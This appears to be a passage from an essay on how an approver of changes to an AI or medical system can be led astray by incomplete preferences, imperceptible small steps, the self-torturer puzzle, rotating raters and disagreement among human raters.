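Suppose a change to the medical system does 10 units of good for each patient who would rather not hear survival statistics, and 6 units of harm for each patient who would want them. The ratifier thinks that between 30% and 60% of patients would rather not hear them, and can't be more precise. The average effect per patient could then be anything from a loss of 1.2 units to a gain of 3.6. Under the inertia assumption, the ratifier keeps the present version. If the changed version had been in force, they would have kept that one for the same reason.

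Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm just by keeping what they have until someone offers them something unambiguously better. People who do this will ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which behavioural economists call the endowment effect and often treat as a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a similar explanation, in which people evaluate the options, find no ranking, and fall back on a conservative policy, rather than overvaluing what they own.

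The same policy can make a sensible person look irrational in an experiment. Suppose a strict ratifier makes three decisions on different occasions:

- With (5, 5) in force, they turn down (6, 1).
- With (6, 1) in force, they turn down (5.5, 5.5).
- With (5, 5) in force, they approve (5.5, 5.5).

The ratifier's three decisions form a cycle if each is read as a preference, with (5, 5) preferred to (6, 1), (6, 1) to (5.5, 5.5), and (5.5, 5.5) to (5, 5). No proposer can lead the ratifier around this cycle, because two of the decisions were refusals. The title of an earlier article, Mandler (2005), *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, names the phenomenon. Some of the circular choices psychologists have collected could likewise come from people who can't be led around a cycle, provided the experiment gave them an option they already had and could keep.

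The price of safety is that the ratifier turns down a great many good changes. They refuse (50, 4.9), although it would multiply accuracy by ten and cost almost nothing in kindness. The more standards they apply, the worse this gets. If a proposed change is equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others, the two rules approve the following shares of proposals:

| Standards | Approve only if better | Approve unless worse |
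|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

When there is only one standard, the strict and lax rules agree. With ten, a ratifier using the strict rule approves almost nothing, while one with the same values using the lax rule approves almost everything. Adding standards to the lax rule makes it laxer, even if the ratifier adds them to be conscientious.

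### A committee inside one person

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a strict ratifier as a committee. He imagines someone choosing a pizza who likes pepperoni and mushrooms, would rather have both than one, and has no stable preference between the two. If they have one topping, they won't swap it for the other. Wentworth interprets the missing preference as a preference for keeping what they have. He points out that a committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each could veto any change.

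He generalises this to any incomplete preferences without cycles. If there are finitely many options, there is always a set of *subagents*, each with a complete ranking, such that the person accepts a change exactly when it makes no subagent worse off. The smallest number of subagents needed is called the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. In the medical example, the subagents are the two scores. The person is therefore protected, and gridlocked, for the same reason as a panel that decides unanimously.

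Some of the gridlock is avoidable. Suppose the proposer can offer a change to (9, 4) and, once that is in place, a second change to (8, 8). A strict ratifier at (5, 5) refuses the first change because it lowers kindness by a point, so they never reach (8, 8), which is better on both standards. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the earlier argument for a similar reason. Subagents who could make binding commitments would allow some changes that set them back, in return for gains elsewhere, and all of them would end up better off.

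Such bargains are risky for a ratifier who faces a proposer. The subagent for kindness gives up one point now in exchange for four later, but the proposer may never make the second offer. Asking for both changes in one proposal is safer, because the ratifier then compares (8, 8) with (5, 5) and approves the proposal without any bargain.

### Whether gaps can be exploited anyway

Some philosophers think that no approval rule can make incomplete preferences rational. Their main argument uses a *money pump*, a series of trades in which someone ends up paying for what they could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's first, simple example, a person holds (5, 5), swaps it for (6, 1), and then swaps that for (4.9, 4.9), which is slightly worse than the original. But their preferences don't require them to make either swap, and if they know the second offer is coming, they can refuse the first.

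Gustafsson therefore builds a more elaborate trap, the *precaution money pump*, for people who do look ahead. The ratifier holds (5, 5) and knows in advance that four offers are coming, the first of which they accept being final. They work backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | (5.9, 0.9) | It is unranked against (5, 5), so they might take it or leave it. |
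| 3rd | (6, 1) | Refusing could lead to (5.9, 0.9), which is worse, and can't lead to anything better. They accept. |
| 2nd | (4.8, 4.8) | Refusing leads to (6, 1), which is unranked against this. They might take it or leave it. |
| 1st | (4.9, 4.9) | Refusing could lead to (4.8, 4.8), which is worse, and can't lead to anything better. They accept. |

So the ratifier takes (4.9, 4.9) straight away, although they could have kept (5, 5) by refusing everything.

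A ratifier who follows either of the simple approval rules avoids this trap. One who approves only what is better refuses all four offers and keeps (5, 5). One who approves whatever isn't worse refuses the first two and takes (6, 1), which is not worse than the original. The ratifier who falls into the trap reasons carefully about the future but doesn't know what they will do when they face options they cannot rank.

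Gustafsson answers that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the person can still reach from it, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. At the fourth offer neither option is worse than the other, so taking (5.9, 0.9) wouldn't be irrational, even for someone who had resolved to keep (5, 5). He also holds that the rationality of an earlier choice can't depend on what the person will actually do later. Together with his other premises, this means that a ratifier who is certain to refuse the fourth offer still ought to accept the third, as a precaution.

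It is hard to see why anyone should guard against something they know they won't do. And even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, the proposer gains nothing from a ratifier who sticks to the strict rule. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues more generally that money-pump conclusions aren't theorems. They rest on substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks a crucial one is probably false.

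### Remembering what one has given up

A third rule avoids the descent without blocking so many good changes. The ratifier approves unranked changes but refuses any version that is worse than one they have already given up. They approve (6, 1), then refuse (0, 2) because it is lower on both standards than (5, 5). They refuse the second step of the shortcut to (−100, −100) for the same reason.

The table shows where a ratifier who starts at (5, 5) ends up under each rule. In the second series, as before, the proposer can make the second offer only if the ratifier accepts the first.

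| Rule | Offers of (6, 1), then (0, 2) | Offers of (9, 4), then (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless worse | (0, 2) | (8, 8) |
| Approve only if better | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Approve unless worse than the current version or any given up | (6, 1) | (8, 8) |

The ratifier should also keep a list of rejected offers. If someone turns down (6, 1) and later accepts (5.9, 0.9), the result is not worse than (5, 5), but it is worse than the offer they rejected. A ratifier who remembers both kinds of option avoids the precaution money pump, because after refusing (6, 1) they also refuse (5.9, 0.9).

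Gustafsson objects that rules of this sort treat sunk costs as reasons. Once (5, 5) is out of reach, the ratifier has to choose between (6, 1) and (0, 2), neither of which is better, and according to the objection it shouldn't matter that they once had (5, 5). The objection has force when the earlier option is gone, as with a job that someone else has since taken. But a ratifier of software or written rules can usually have the old version restored from a copy. If (5, 5) is still available, it isn't a sunk cost, and the ratifier can refuse (0, 2) simply because (5, 5) is better.

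Memory also makes the ratifier's answers depend on which options they held earlier. Suppose they go from (5, 5) to (7, 7), which is better, and then to (8, 0), which is unranked against (7, 7). If the proposer now offers (5, 5), they have to refuse, because it is worse than the (7, 7) they gave up. A ratifier with the same values who had gone straight from (5, 5) to (8, 0) could accept. The first ratifier may still return to (7, 7), but the proposer chooses the offers and may never offer it. The rule works much better if ratifiers can bring back earlier options themselves.

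It also doesn't prevent lopsided changes. The ratifier may go from (5, 5) to (5.1, −100) in a single step, since they have never given up a version that beats the new one on both standards. By their own rule this isn't drift, because they would have accepted the new version at the start. They may still be appalled by it, in which case they did have a ranking of the two versions and should have used it.

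### When the end and the start are unranked

A start-to-end comparison is enough to reject (0, 2) without deciding how to trade accuracy against kindness, since it is lower than (5, 5) on both. But if the latest version is (6, 1), it is higher on one standard and lower on the other, so the ratifier cannot rank it against (5, 5) and needs a rule for what to do next.

If the ratifier lets the latest version stand unless it is worse than the original, the proposer only has to finish with one score slightly higher than it began. Starting from (5, 5), the proposer can take the system through any number of bad versions and stop at (5.1, −100). The proposer gains even more if the ratifier treats each version that passes as the new original. Then (6, 1) passes against (5, 5), and at the next review (0, 2) passes against (6, 1).

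If the ratifier restores the original, (5, 5), unless the latest version is better, (5.1, −100) fails. The ratifier can then be lax about single steps while still being strict about the overall change. For example, they can approve (9, 4) provisionally, see whether (8, 8) follows, and go back to (5, 5) if it doesn't. However, a bad version may be in force until the review, and the rule excludes (50, 4.9) along with the bad versions.

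A ratifier who finds that too strict can set a floor for each standard, measured from the original. With a floor of 4 on both, (9, 4) and (50, 4.9) are acceptable, while (6, 1) and (5.1, −100) are not. A floor alone would let the proposer lower both scores to 4, so the ratifier must also refuse anything worse than (5, 5).

Even the strictest comparison of the last version with the first does not reveal whether a version in between was better. Suppose the chain runs from (5, 5) to (9, 9), then to (10, 5.5), and then to (6, 6), and the ratifier cannot rank either of the last two versions against the one before it. The last version passes the comparison with the first, although it is three points below (9, 9) on each standard.

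## Steps too small to notice

A ratifier may be able to rank any two versions that are far enough apart but see no difference between neighbouring ones. Suppose each proposal softens one phrase in the medical system's answers. The ratifier reads the old and new answers side by side, prefers neither, and approves the change. After two hundred such changes the warnings are gone, although the ratifier saw no reason to object to any single change.

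Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave up this assumption because people can't tell very similar values apart. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each of the next 400 cups contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

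### A threshold for noticing

Let u(x) be the value of option x to the ratifier, and let δ be the largest difference they overlook. They prefer x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Strict preference is still transitive. If the ratifier prefers x to y and y to z, then u(x) is greater than u(z) + 2δ, so they also prefer x to z. "No noticeable difference" isn't transitive, because several gaps smaller than δ can add up to one larger than δ.

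Luce called preferences of this kind a *semiorder*. In the definition that Suzuki takes from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, a semiorder meets three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If someone prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- If someone prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, they prefer w to z or z to y.

Scott and Suppes proved that preferences over a finite set of options meet these conditions if and only if some u and δ reproduce those preferences.

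The last condition separates this ratifier from one who can't weigh accuracy against kindness. The second ratifier prefers (7, 7) to (6, 6) and (6, 6) to (5, 5), but can't rank (8, 0) against any of them. A semiorder doesn't allow this, because when two options are two noticeable steps apart, every other option must be noticeably below the upper one or noticeably above the lower one.

Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only if it exceeds a quarter of a cube, and accepts any cup that doesn't seem worse than the present one. The proposer starts from cup 0 and moves 25 cups at a time:

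| Approval | Cup offered | Extra sugar compared with the cup in force | Extra sugar compared with cup 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25 | 0.25 cubes | 0.25 cubes |
| 2nd | 50 | 0.25 cubes | 0.5 cubes |
| 8th | 200 | 0.25 cubes | 2 cubes |
| 16th | 400 | 0.25 cubes | 4 cubes |

Sixteen approvals take the drinker from one cube to five. If the proposer had offered cup 26 at the start, the drinker would have refused it. This takes more approvals than leading someone who can't rank the options, who could be led to any destination in two. Each approval makes the ratifier worse off by at most δ, so the number of approvals needed grows in proportion to the total loss.

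Thresholds often grow with the quantity, a regularity known as Weber's law, so the proposer can take larger steps as the drink gets worse. If the drinker overlooks any increase of up to 10%, the first step, from one cube, can add only a tenth of a cube, but a step from 4.5 cubes can add nearly half a cube.

A drinker who accepts only noticeable improvements never leaves cup 0. But suppose the drinker currently has cup 100 and is offered cup 80, which has a fifth of a cube less sugar. They refuse because they can't taste the improvement, even though five such improvements would bring them back to cup 0.

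### The self-torturer

Insisting on a noticeable gain no longer protects the ratifier if the proposer attaches such a gain to every step. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, but he must then return to his current setting and decide whether to move up by one. If he does, he gets $10,000 and can never permanently return to a lower setting.

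The puzzle rests on four premises:

1. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. At every setting, he therefore prefers stopping one setting higher, with another $10,000, to stopping where he is.
3. He prefers stopping at 0 with nothing to stopping at 1000, in excruciating pain, with $10 million.
4. A rational person who must choose between two options takes the one they prefer.

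If all four are true, he moves up every week for about 19 years and ends up at a setting he would give back all the money to escape. His preferences form a cycle, and the device moves him through it one step at a time. Anyone who follows Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences on the most important criterion, here pain, would choose the same way.

Quinn wrote of the self-torturer, "Most of us are like him in one way or another," in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will make a person look fatter. He suspected the same of smoking and idleness.

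### Which premise to give up

Quinn kept the man's preferences but rejected the premise that he must always act on them. He advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. This conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice, on which it is irrational to pass up something you would prefer, all things considered. Suppose the man plans to stop at 200. When he gets there, he has learned nothing unexpected. The next step still pays $10,000 and still makes no difference he can feel, and his choice of 200 over 201 was arbitrary. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention, and concludes that solutions relying on plans are incomplete.

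A ratifier is in a better position than the self-torturer because they don't need to rely on willpower. They can write a limit on total change into the approval rules and have someone else enforce it.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy denied instead that the man should prefer every next setting. They argued in 1997 that some steps must make a difference, whether or not he notices it. Some invented figures show why this is plausible. Suppose he would want $20 million to put up with setting 1000. Each step then adds, on average, pain that he would want $20,000 to bear, and pays him only $10,000. The steps can't all be worth taking. If the pain at setting s costs him 20s² dollars, the results are:

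| Stops at | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 1000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

The step from 249 to 250 adds pain equivalent to $9,980, and the step from 250 to 251 adds pain equivalent to $10,020. The two steps feel the same to him, but he should take the first and refuse the second.

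The philosopher Richard Chappell takes a similar view in a blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011). He distinguishes between two experiences being the same and a person being unable to tell them apart. Identity is transitive but the inability to tell things apart isn't, so the settings can still differ in pain even if the man can't tell any one from the next. On this view, he faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. He knows that one setting is best but not which, and he can make a rough estimate by comparing settings that are far apart.

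Joe Rachiele objected in the comments that this changes the subject, because Quinn's man doesn't care about pain he could never detect and so has no hidden best setting to estimate. The man's preferences are intransitive, Rachiele argued, and Quinn wanted to know what someone with those preferences should do. Chappell answered that such preferences are unreasonable and that the man ought to change them, because "better than" is transitive, unlike "not noticeably more painful than". Rachiele didn't accept that "better than" has to be transitive, and much of the disagreement about Quinn's puzzle is over whether it does.

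They also disagreed about whether the man could detect a single step indirectly. Suppose setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no worse than setting 2. Then settings 1 and 2 must differ, although he can't tell them apart directly. Rachiele replied that Quinn rules this out by making the steps so small that comparison with a third setting doesn't help.

However small Quinn makes the steps, at least one must be detectable by comparing its two settings with some third setting. Suppose instead that any two neighbouring settings compared in the same way with every setting on the dial. Then 0 would compare in the same way as 1, 1 as 2, and so on up to 1000. Comparing in the same way is transitive, so 0 and 1000 would compare in the same way with every setting, including 1000 itself. But 0 feels different from 1000, whereas 1000 doesn't feel different from itself.

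This proof assumes that the man always gives the same answer to the same comparison. If his answers vary, the chance that he calls a setting worse than setting 0 must still rise from about zero to about one over the thousand steps, an average of a tenth of a percentage point per step. At least one step must make that much difference. But confirming a difference of that size could take about four million trials at each of the two settings, so in practice he would never find it.

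Like Quinn, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, keep the man's preferences but deny that each choice must follow them. They don't require him to make a plan, as Quinn does. They argue from what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Writing a book is one. How good the book has to be and how long it may take are both vague, so no single idle morning ruins the project, but enough of them will. In the same way, a man whose project is to live without serious pain must stop somewhere, even if there is no particular step he has to refuse.

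In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have vague projects. He finds it strange to aim for some vague level that counts as enough, and thinks an interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If more pain is always worse, each step does some harm of its own, and some steps aren't worth taking.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet anyone who keeps going ends up with no sand. Nobody concludes from this that we need new rules of logic for sand, and Elson argues that if vague projects only produce more cases of the same paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice either. Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the objection and denied that the self-torturer puzzle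 depends on the paradox of the heap. Elson thinks their argument fails for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most vague projects anyway.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that one more step seems so reasonable because people take a shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similarity and decide on the difference. The self-torturer's current and next settings are similar in pain and different in money, so he takes the money. Like Arntzenius and McCarthy, Voorhoeve and Binmore reject the preference for the next setting at every step, but they also explain why people have it. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, applies the same explanation to an argument by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin,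 who hold that certain cyclic preferences about pain are entirely reasonable. Voorhoeve thinks we should distrust those preferences because they may come from a bias.

The similarity explanation is the most useful of these for a ratifier because it describes what the proposer does, which is to keep the loss small enough to ignore and make the gain large enough to decide the matter. A ratifier who knows this can count the small losses instead of ignoring each one.

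### Approvers and jars of pennies

In the experiment closest to the case of a lone ratifier, people approved other people's estimates (Gino and Bazerman, 2009, *When misconduct goes unnoticed*). Gino and Bazerman suspected that an auditor who would refuse to sign accounts that suddenly broke the law might sign the same accounts if the client had stretched the law a little further each year.

In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They received 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10%.

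Each jar held about $10 throughout. For half the participants, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, were more than 10% too high by the fourth round, and reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups judged the same estimates of the same jars.

Someone who knowingly approved a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and risked an average penalty of 50 cents, so cheating paid slightly. Both groups had this same incentive, so it can't explain the large difference reported between them. Over the last six rounds, people approved 52% of the estimates after a gradual rise and 24% after a sudden one. In the round of the jump, they approved 26% and 3%, respectively.

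A second study, with 74 people, tested whether the gradual rise had changed what the approvers believed. They approved 43% of the $14 estimates after a gradual rise and 12% after a jump. (The article's statistical test counts 200 decisions, although 74 people judging two estimates each make 148. The difference in approval rates would be significant with either count.) Participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. These averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump, so even the first group didn't believe the figures they had been approving. Gino and Bazerman concluded from all four of their studies that people partly fail to notice gradual erosion.

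If this were right, it would be direct evidence that small steps can lead a lone approver astray. The approvers could see the jar every time, and the previous estimate was irrelevant to whether the current one was honest. Anyone who judged each estimate against its jar would have approved the same share in both groups.

The result hasn't held up. In February 2025 Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Gino can record what they know about the data. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the article that didn't confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. According to the same page, Gino helped collect the data for all four studies, and her co-author never had the raw data or the data needed to reproduce the results. Bodenschatz and Walkowitz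 also found no general effect among 681 participants, about nine times as many as in the first jar study.

Research on people's own misconduct doesn't fill the gap. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *The slippery slope* that small transgressions lead to larger ones, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of others. But in four bribery experiments, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor forms. In any case, someone who cheats may want to keep cheating for reasons that don't apply to someone who checks other people's work.

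The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that approvers accept gradually what they would refuse at once, but it doesn't show that they are immune either. People miss differences below some threshold, so anyone who approves whatever they can't tell from the current version will drift if a proposer keeps each step below that threshold. Nobody has reliably shown how often real approvers work this way. The jar experiment also gave participants a fixed standard to check every proposal against, which many ratifiers lack.

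### Keeping the original to hand

A start-to-end comparison works better here than against the other kinds of drift discussed so far, because it measures the total loss from all the steps. A ratifier with a threshold δ will notice that the latest version is worse than the original as soon as the total loss exceeds δ, however many changes the proposer makes. In the coffee example, cup 25 passes the comparison and cup 50 fails. With unranked options, by contrast, even (5.1, −100) could pass against (5, 5).

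The ratifier can catch even losses smaller than δ by keeping a third version for reference. The coffee drinker can't tell cup 20 from cup 0. But cup 0 is noticeably less sweet than cup 30, and cup 20 isn't, so cup 20 must contain more sugar than cup 0. This also works for written answers if the ratifier keeps a version slightly worse than the original and compares both the original and the latest version with it.

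As with unranked options, a version that passes must not replace the original as the standard for later reviews, or the drinker reaches cup 400 at the sixteenth review. The ratifier also has to compare the latest version directly with the first, rather than with a memory of it, because people get used to what they have.

Comparing each setting with the starting point also helps only if there is a way back. The self-torturer can compare his present setting with 0 every week, but he can't return to 0. Even if he could, he could miss a better setting in between. With the invented figures for the cost of pain, setting 490 passes the comparison because it is worth $98,000 more than never starting, although setting 250 was worth $1.25 million more than never starting.

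A proposer who knows how the ratifier compares versions can try to spread the losses across many standards. If the ratifier checks forty standards, the proposer can lower each by slightly less than the ratifier would notice. The latest version then looks as good as the original on every standard, although it is worse on all forty. Checking each standard again won't reveal this. The ratifier has to judge the two versions as wholes, or measure the differences and add them up.

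## Raters who change from one approval to the next

Approvers work in shifts, go on holiday and change jobs, so a post passes from one person to another. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, take turns approving changes to the medical system. Only one of them decides at a time, so the post looks like a single ratifier. Each doctor has a complete, transitive ranking, sticks to it and notices every difference. The proof still fails, because Ben's preference for v₁ over v₀ and Ana's preference for v₂ over v₁ don't determine how either of them ranks v₂ against v₀.

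### Two people and one issue

This example is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. Versions of the system differ only in how much detail they give, so they lie on a line. Ana's ideal point is 0, Ben's is 1, and each prefers the version nearer their own ideal point. The version in force is at 0.

| On duty | In force | Proposal | Approver's distance | Absent doctor's distance |
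|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 1.9 | 1 → 0.9 | 0 → 1.9 |
| Ana | 1.9 | −1.8 | 1.9 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 2.8 |
| Ben | −1.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 → 2.7 | 1.8 → 3.7 |
| Ana | 3.7 | −3.6 | 3.7 → 3.6 | 2.7 → 4.6 |

Each approval moves the version 0.1 closer to the approving doctor's ideal point and 1.9 further from the absent doctor's. The version started at Ana's ideal point, 1 away from Ben's. After four approvals, it is 3.6 from Ana's and 4.6 from Ben's, so both doctors prefer the starting version to the final one.

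A proposer can't do this to a committee that votes by majority on a single issue, because the votes keep bringing the outcome back toward what the median voter prefers. The chaos theorems need at least three voters and two dimensions. If Ana and Ben sat together, a majority would require both of them, and nothing could replace 0. When they take turns, the absent doctor can't vote, so the proposer can do it with only two people and one issue.

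### How far the chain can travel

With enough approvals, the proposer can move the version any distance from the midpoint between the doctors' ideal points. Each approval can add almost the distance between those ideal points, which is 1 here. (The proposals in the table add 0.9 each time.) If the doctors nearly agreed, with Ben's ideal point at 0.01 instead of 1, the proposer could still get equally far but would need about a hundred times as many approvals.

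The same reasoning covers any number of raters and issues. Suppose the smallest circle containing all the ideal points has radius R. While one person is on duty, the version can't move farther from that person's ideal point, which is at most R from the centre. One term of duty can therefore move the version at most 2R farther from the centre. A committee's limit, twice the radius of the yolk, tends to shrink as the committee grows, whereas adding people to a rota either enlarges this circle or leaves it unchanged.

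The limit applies to each term rather than to each proposal, because the proof for a single ratifier holds until somebody else takes over. Long terms are therefore a real protection, since ten years contain only ten one-year terms but more than 500 weekly shifts.

Limiting the size of each change also works well on a line, because every outward move in the table jumps over the approver's ideal point. If no change may be larger than s, a version that starts between the two ideal points can never get more than s/2 beyond either of them.

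With two issues, this protection disappears. Suppose Ana's preferred version is at (0, 0) and Ben's is at (1, 0), where the version in force also starts. While Ana is on duty, the proposer can move the version around her in arbitrarily small steps, each ending slightly closer to her than the last, until it is near (−1, 0), about 2 from Ben. When Ben takes over, the proposer can move it around him to about (3, 0), and then, with Ana back on duty, around her to about (−3, 0). A majority of three on a plane would stop such a path, as in the triangle earlier.

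### When the proposer can't choose who is on duty

Suppose a coin toss decides which doctor is on duty for each proposal. Each approval then takes an average of two shifts, so the four approvals in the table take an average of eight instead of four.

Hiding the rota doesn't help either. If the proposer offers −1.8 while Ben is on duty, Ben refuses, the version stays at 1.9, and the proposer can make the same offer next time. A refusal hinders the proposer only if it also binds the other doctor. Under that rule, a proposer who couldn't see the rota would get all four changes through at the first attempt only one time in 16. As with an inconsistent ratifier, though, somebody would have to decide when a reworded proposal counts as the same one.

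Ben can stop the chain by looking ahead. Suppose two decisions remain, his and then Ana's. If he accepts 1.9, Ana will accept −1.8, which is 2.8 from his ideal point. If he refuses, Ana will keep the version at 0, which is only 1 away, so he refuses. Foresight helps him more than it helped the committees that Ali and colleagues studied, which could foresee every step and still ended up at the proposer's favourite. But Ben has to know who comes next, what they want and what the proposer will offer them. A rater on a large rota is unlikely to know any of this.

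### One rater, a fresh panel or a fixed one

When a different rater makes each decision, a change can pass if anyone in the pool prefers it, since the proposer can wait for that person. In the terms used earlier, each rater alone is a winning coalition, and the Nakamura number is 2. Even two versions can then form a cycle. Ben approves a move from 0.3 to 0.7, Ana approves the move back, and this can repeat forever. The only protection left is that a change every rater dislikes can't pass in one step.

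A fresh panel that votes by majority sounds much safer, but its membership changes and its majority may change too. Suppose 60% of a large pool share Ana's ideal point and 40% share Ben's. If every panel is a random sample, the minority controls some of them:

| Panel size | Chance that the minority controls it | Average number of panels until this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 2.8 |
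| 5 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 27% | 3.8 |
| 25 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 101 | 2% | about 50 |

Panels of three or five barely slow the proposer down. A panel of 101 does slow the proposer, but few organisations would convene that many people to approve a change of wording. When there are several issues, each panel's majority preferences can also contain cycles.

When there is one issue, the median voter still protects a fixed panel. With two or more issues, the chaos theorems apply to the panel, but the proposer still needs a majority of the same people every time. Those people can also remember the original and ask to vote on it again. A fresh panel could do so only if somebody had kept the original and told the panel about it.

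### How much raters disagree

Companies that train chatbots use large pools of raters, who each see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score answers, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Nobody in this process approves a chain of changes, but the data show how often a second rater would have chosen differently.

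The rating work is divided among many people. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that usually at most one person labels each comparison. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. About 2,600 of the sets of answers they compared had ten or more raters. MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair of answers, is more useful here. According to *RE-PO* (2025), 227 people contributed to its training portion.

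In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why raters disagree. Not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another dataset. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. If most disagreements were slips, the same rater would often give a different answer when asked again. Differences in taste are more useful to a proposer who can exploit a rota of raters, because the proposer can rely on each rater to repeat their verdict.

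Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two kinds of rater in MultiPref, crowdworkers and screened experts. Two of each rated every pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A proposer could switch back and forth between the two answers in such a pair by sending them to experts and crowdworkers in turn, and every approval would be unanimous.

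Yet both groups ranked the six models that wrote the answers the same way, because reversals on individual pairs largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha warns that this depends on having so few models, and estimates that changing the group would move at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. In a chain of approvals, each verdict determines which version the next rater sees and is never averaged with the others, so the relevant figure is the disagreement on individual pairs.

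When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who gave the least consistent answers, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). They argue that many of the removed answers didn't reflect real preferences. That may be a good reason to exclude those raters, but whoever sets the test for joining a panel still has some control over its decisions.

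### Cycles in pooled preferences

The clearest comparison of individuals with panels comes from graphic design. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional designers and divided them into two fixed panels of five. For each prompt, the designers compared four AI-generated images, two at a time, on one of nine criteria. No designer's released choices contained a cycle, but the panels' majority preferences did for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would have produced cycles for 21% of prompts.

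This is Condorcet's paradox in real data, though it occurred less often than it would by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak common ranking with individual variation, not opposing factions. The data are less informative about individual consistency because each designer kept choosing until their ranking was settled.

All five designers agreed on 17% of the pairs, 36% split four to one, and 47% split three to two. As a rough estimate, if one designer at a time were on duty and the proposer could wait for the right one, it could get a change approved in either direction on 83% of the pairs. A majority vote of the same five designers would approve only one direction on each pair, so a proposer could get a series of changes approved that ended where it started only on the prompts with a majority cycle. Requiring unanimity would rule out cycles, but the panel could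 choose a winner on only 17% of the pairs.

Results from larger pools are similar. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven sets of human votes on AI models. In four of them, the majority preferences aren't transitive. Among eight image generators, for example, voters preferred B to D 52% of the time, D to C 52% of the time, and C to B 51% of the time. Margins this narrow could easily be due to sampling error. All seven sets also have a Condorcet winner, and the winning image generator beat every rival at least 60% of the time. A chain of majority votes would stop if it reached such a winner, but the proposer doesn't have to offer it.

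Cycles are even rarer in national electorates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys on 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust case without a Condorcet winner. They suggest that one or a few lines of political conflict shape most people's preferences.

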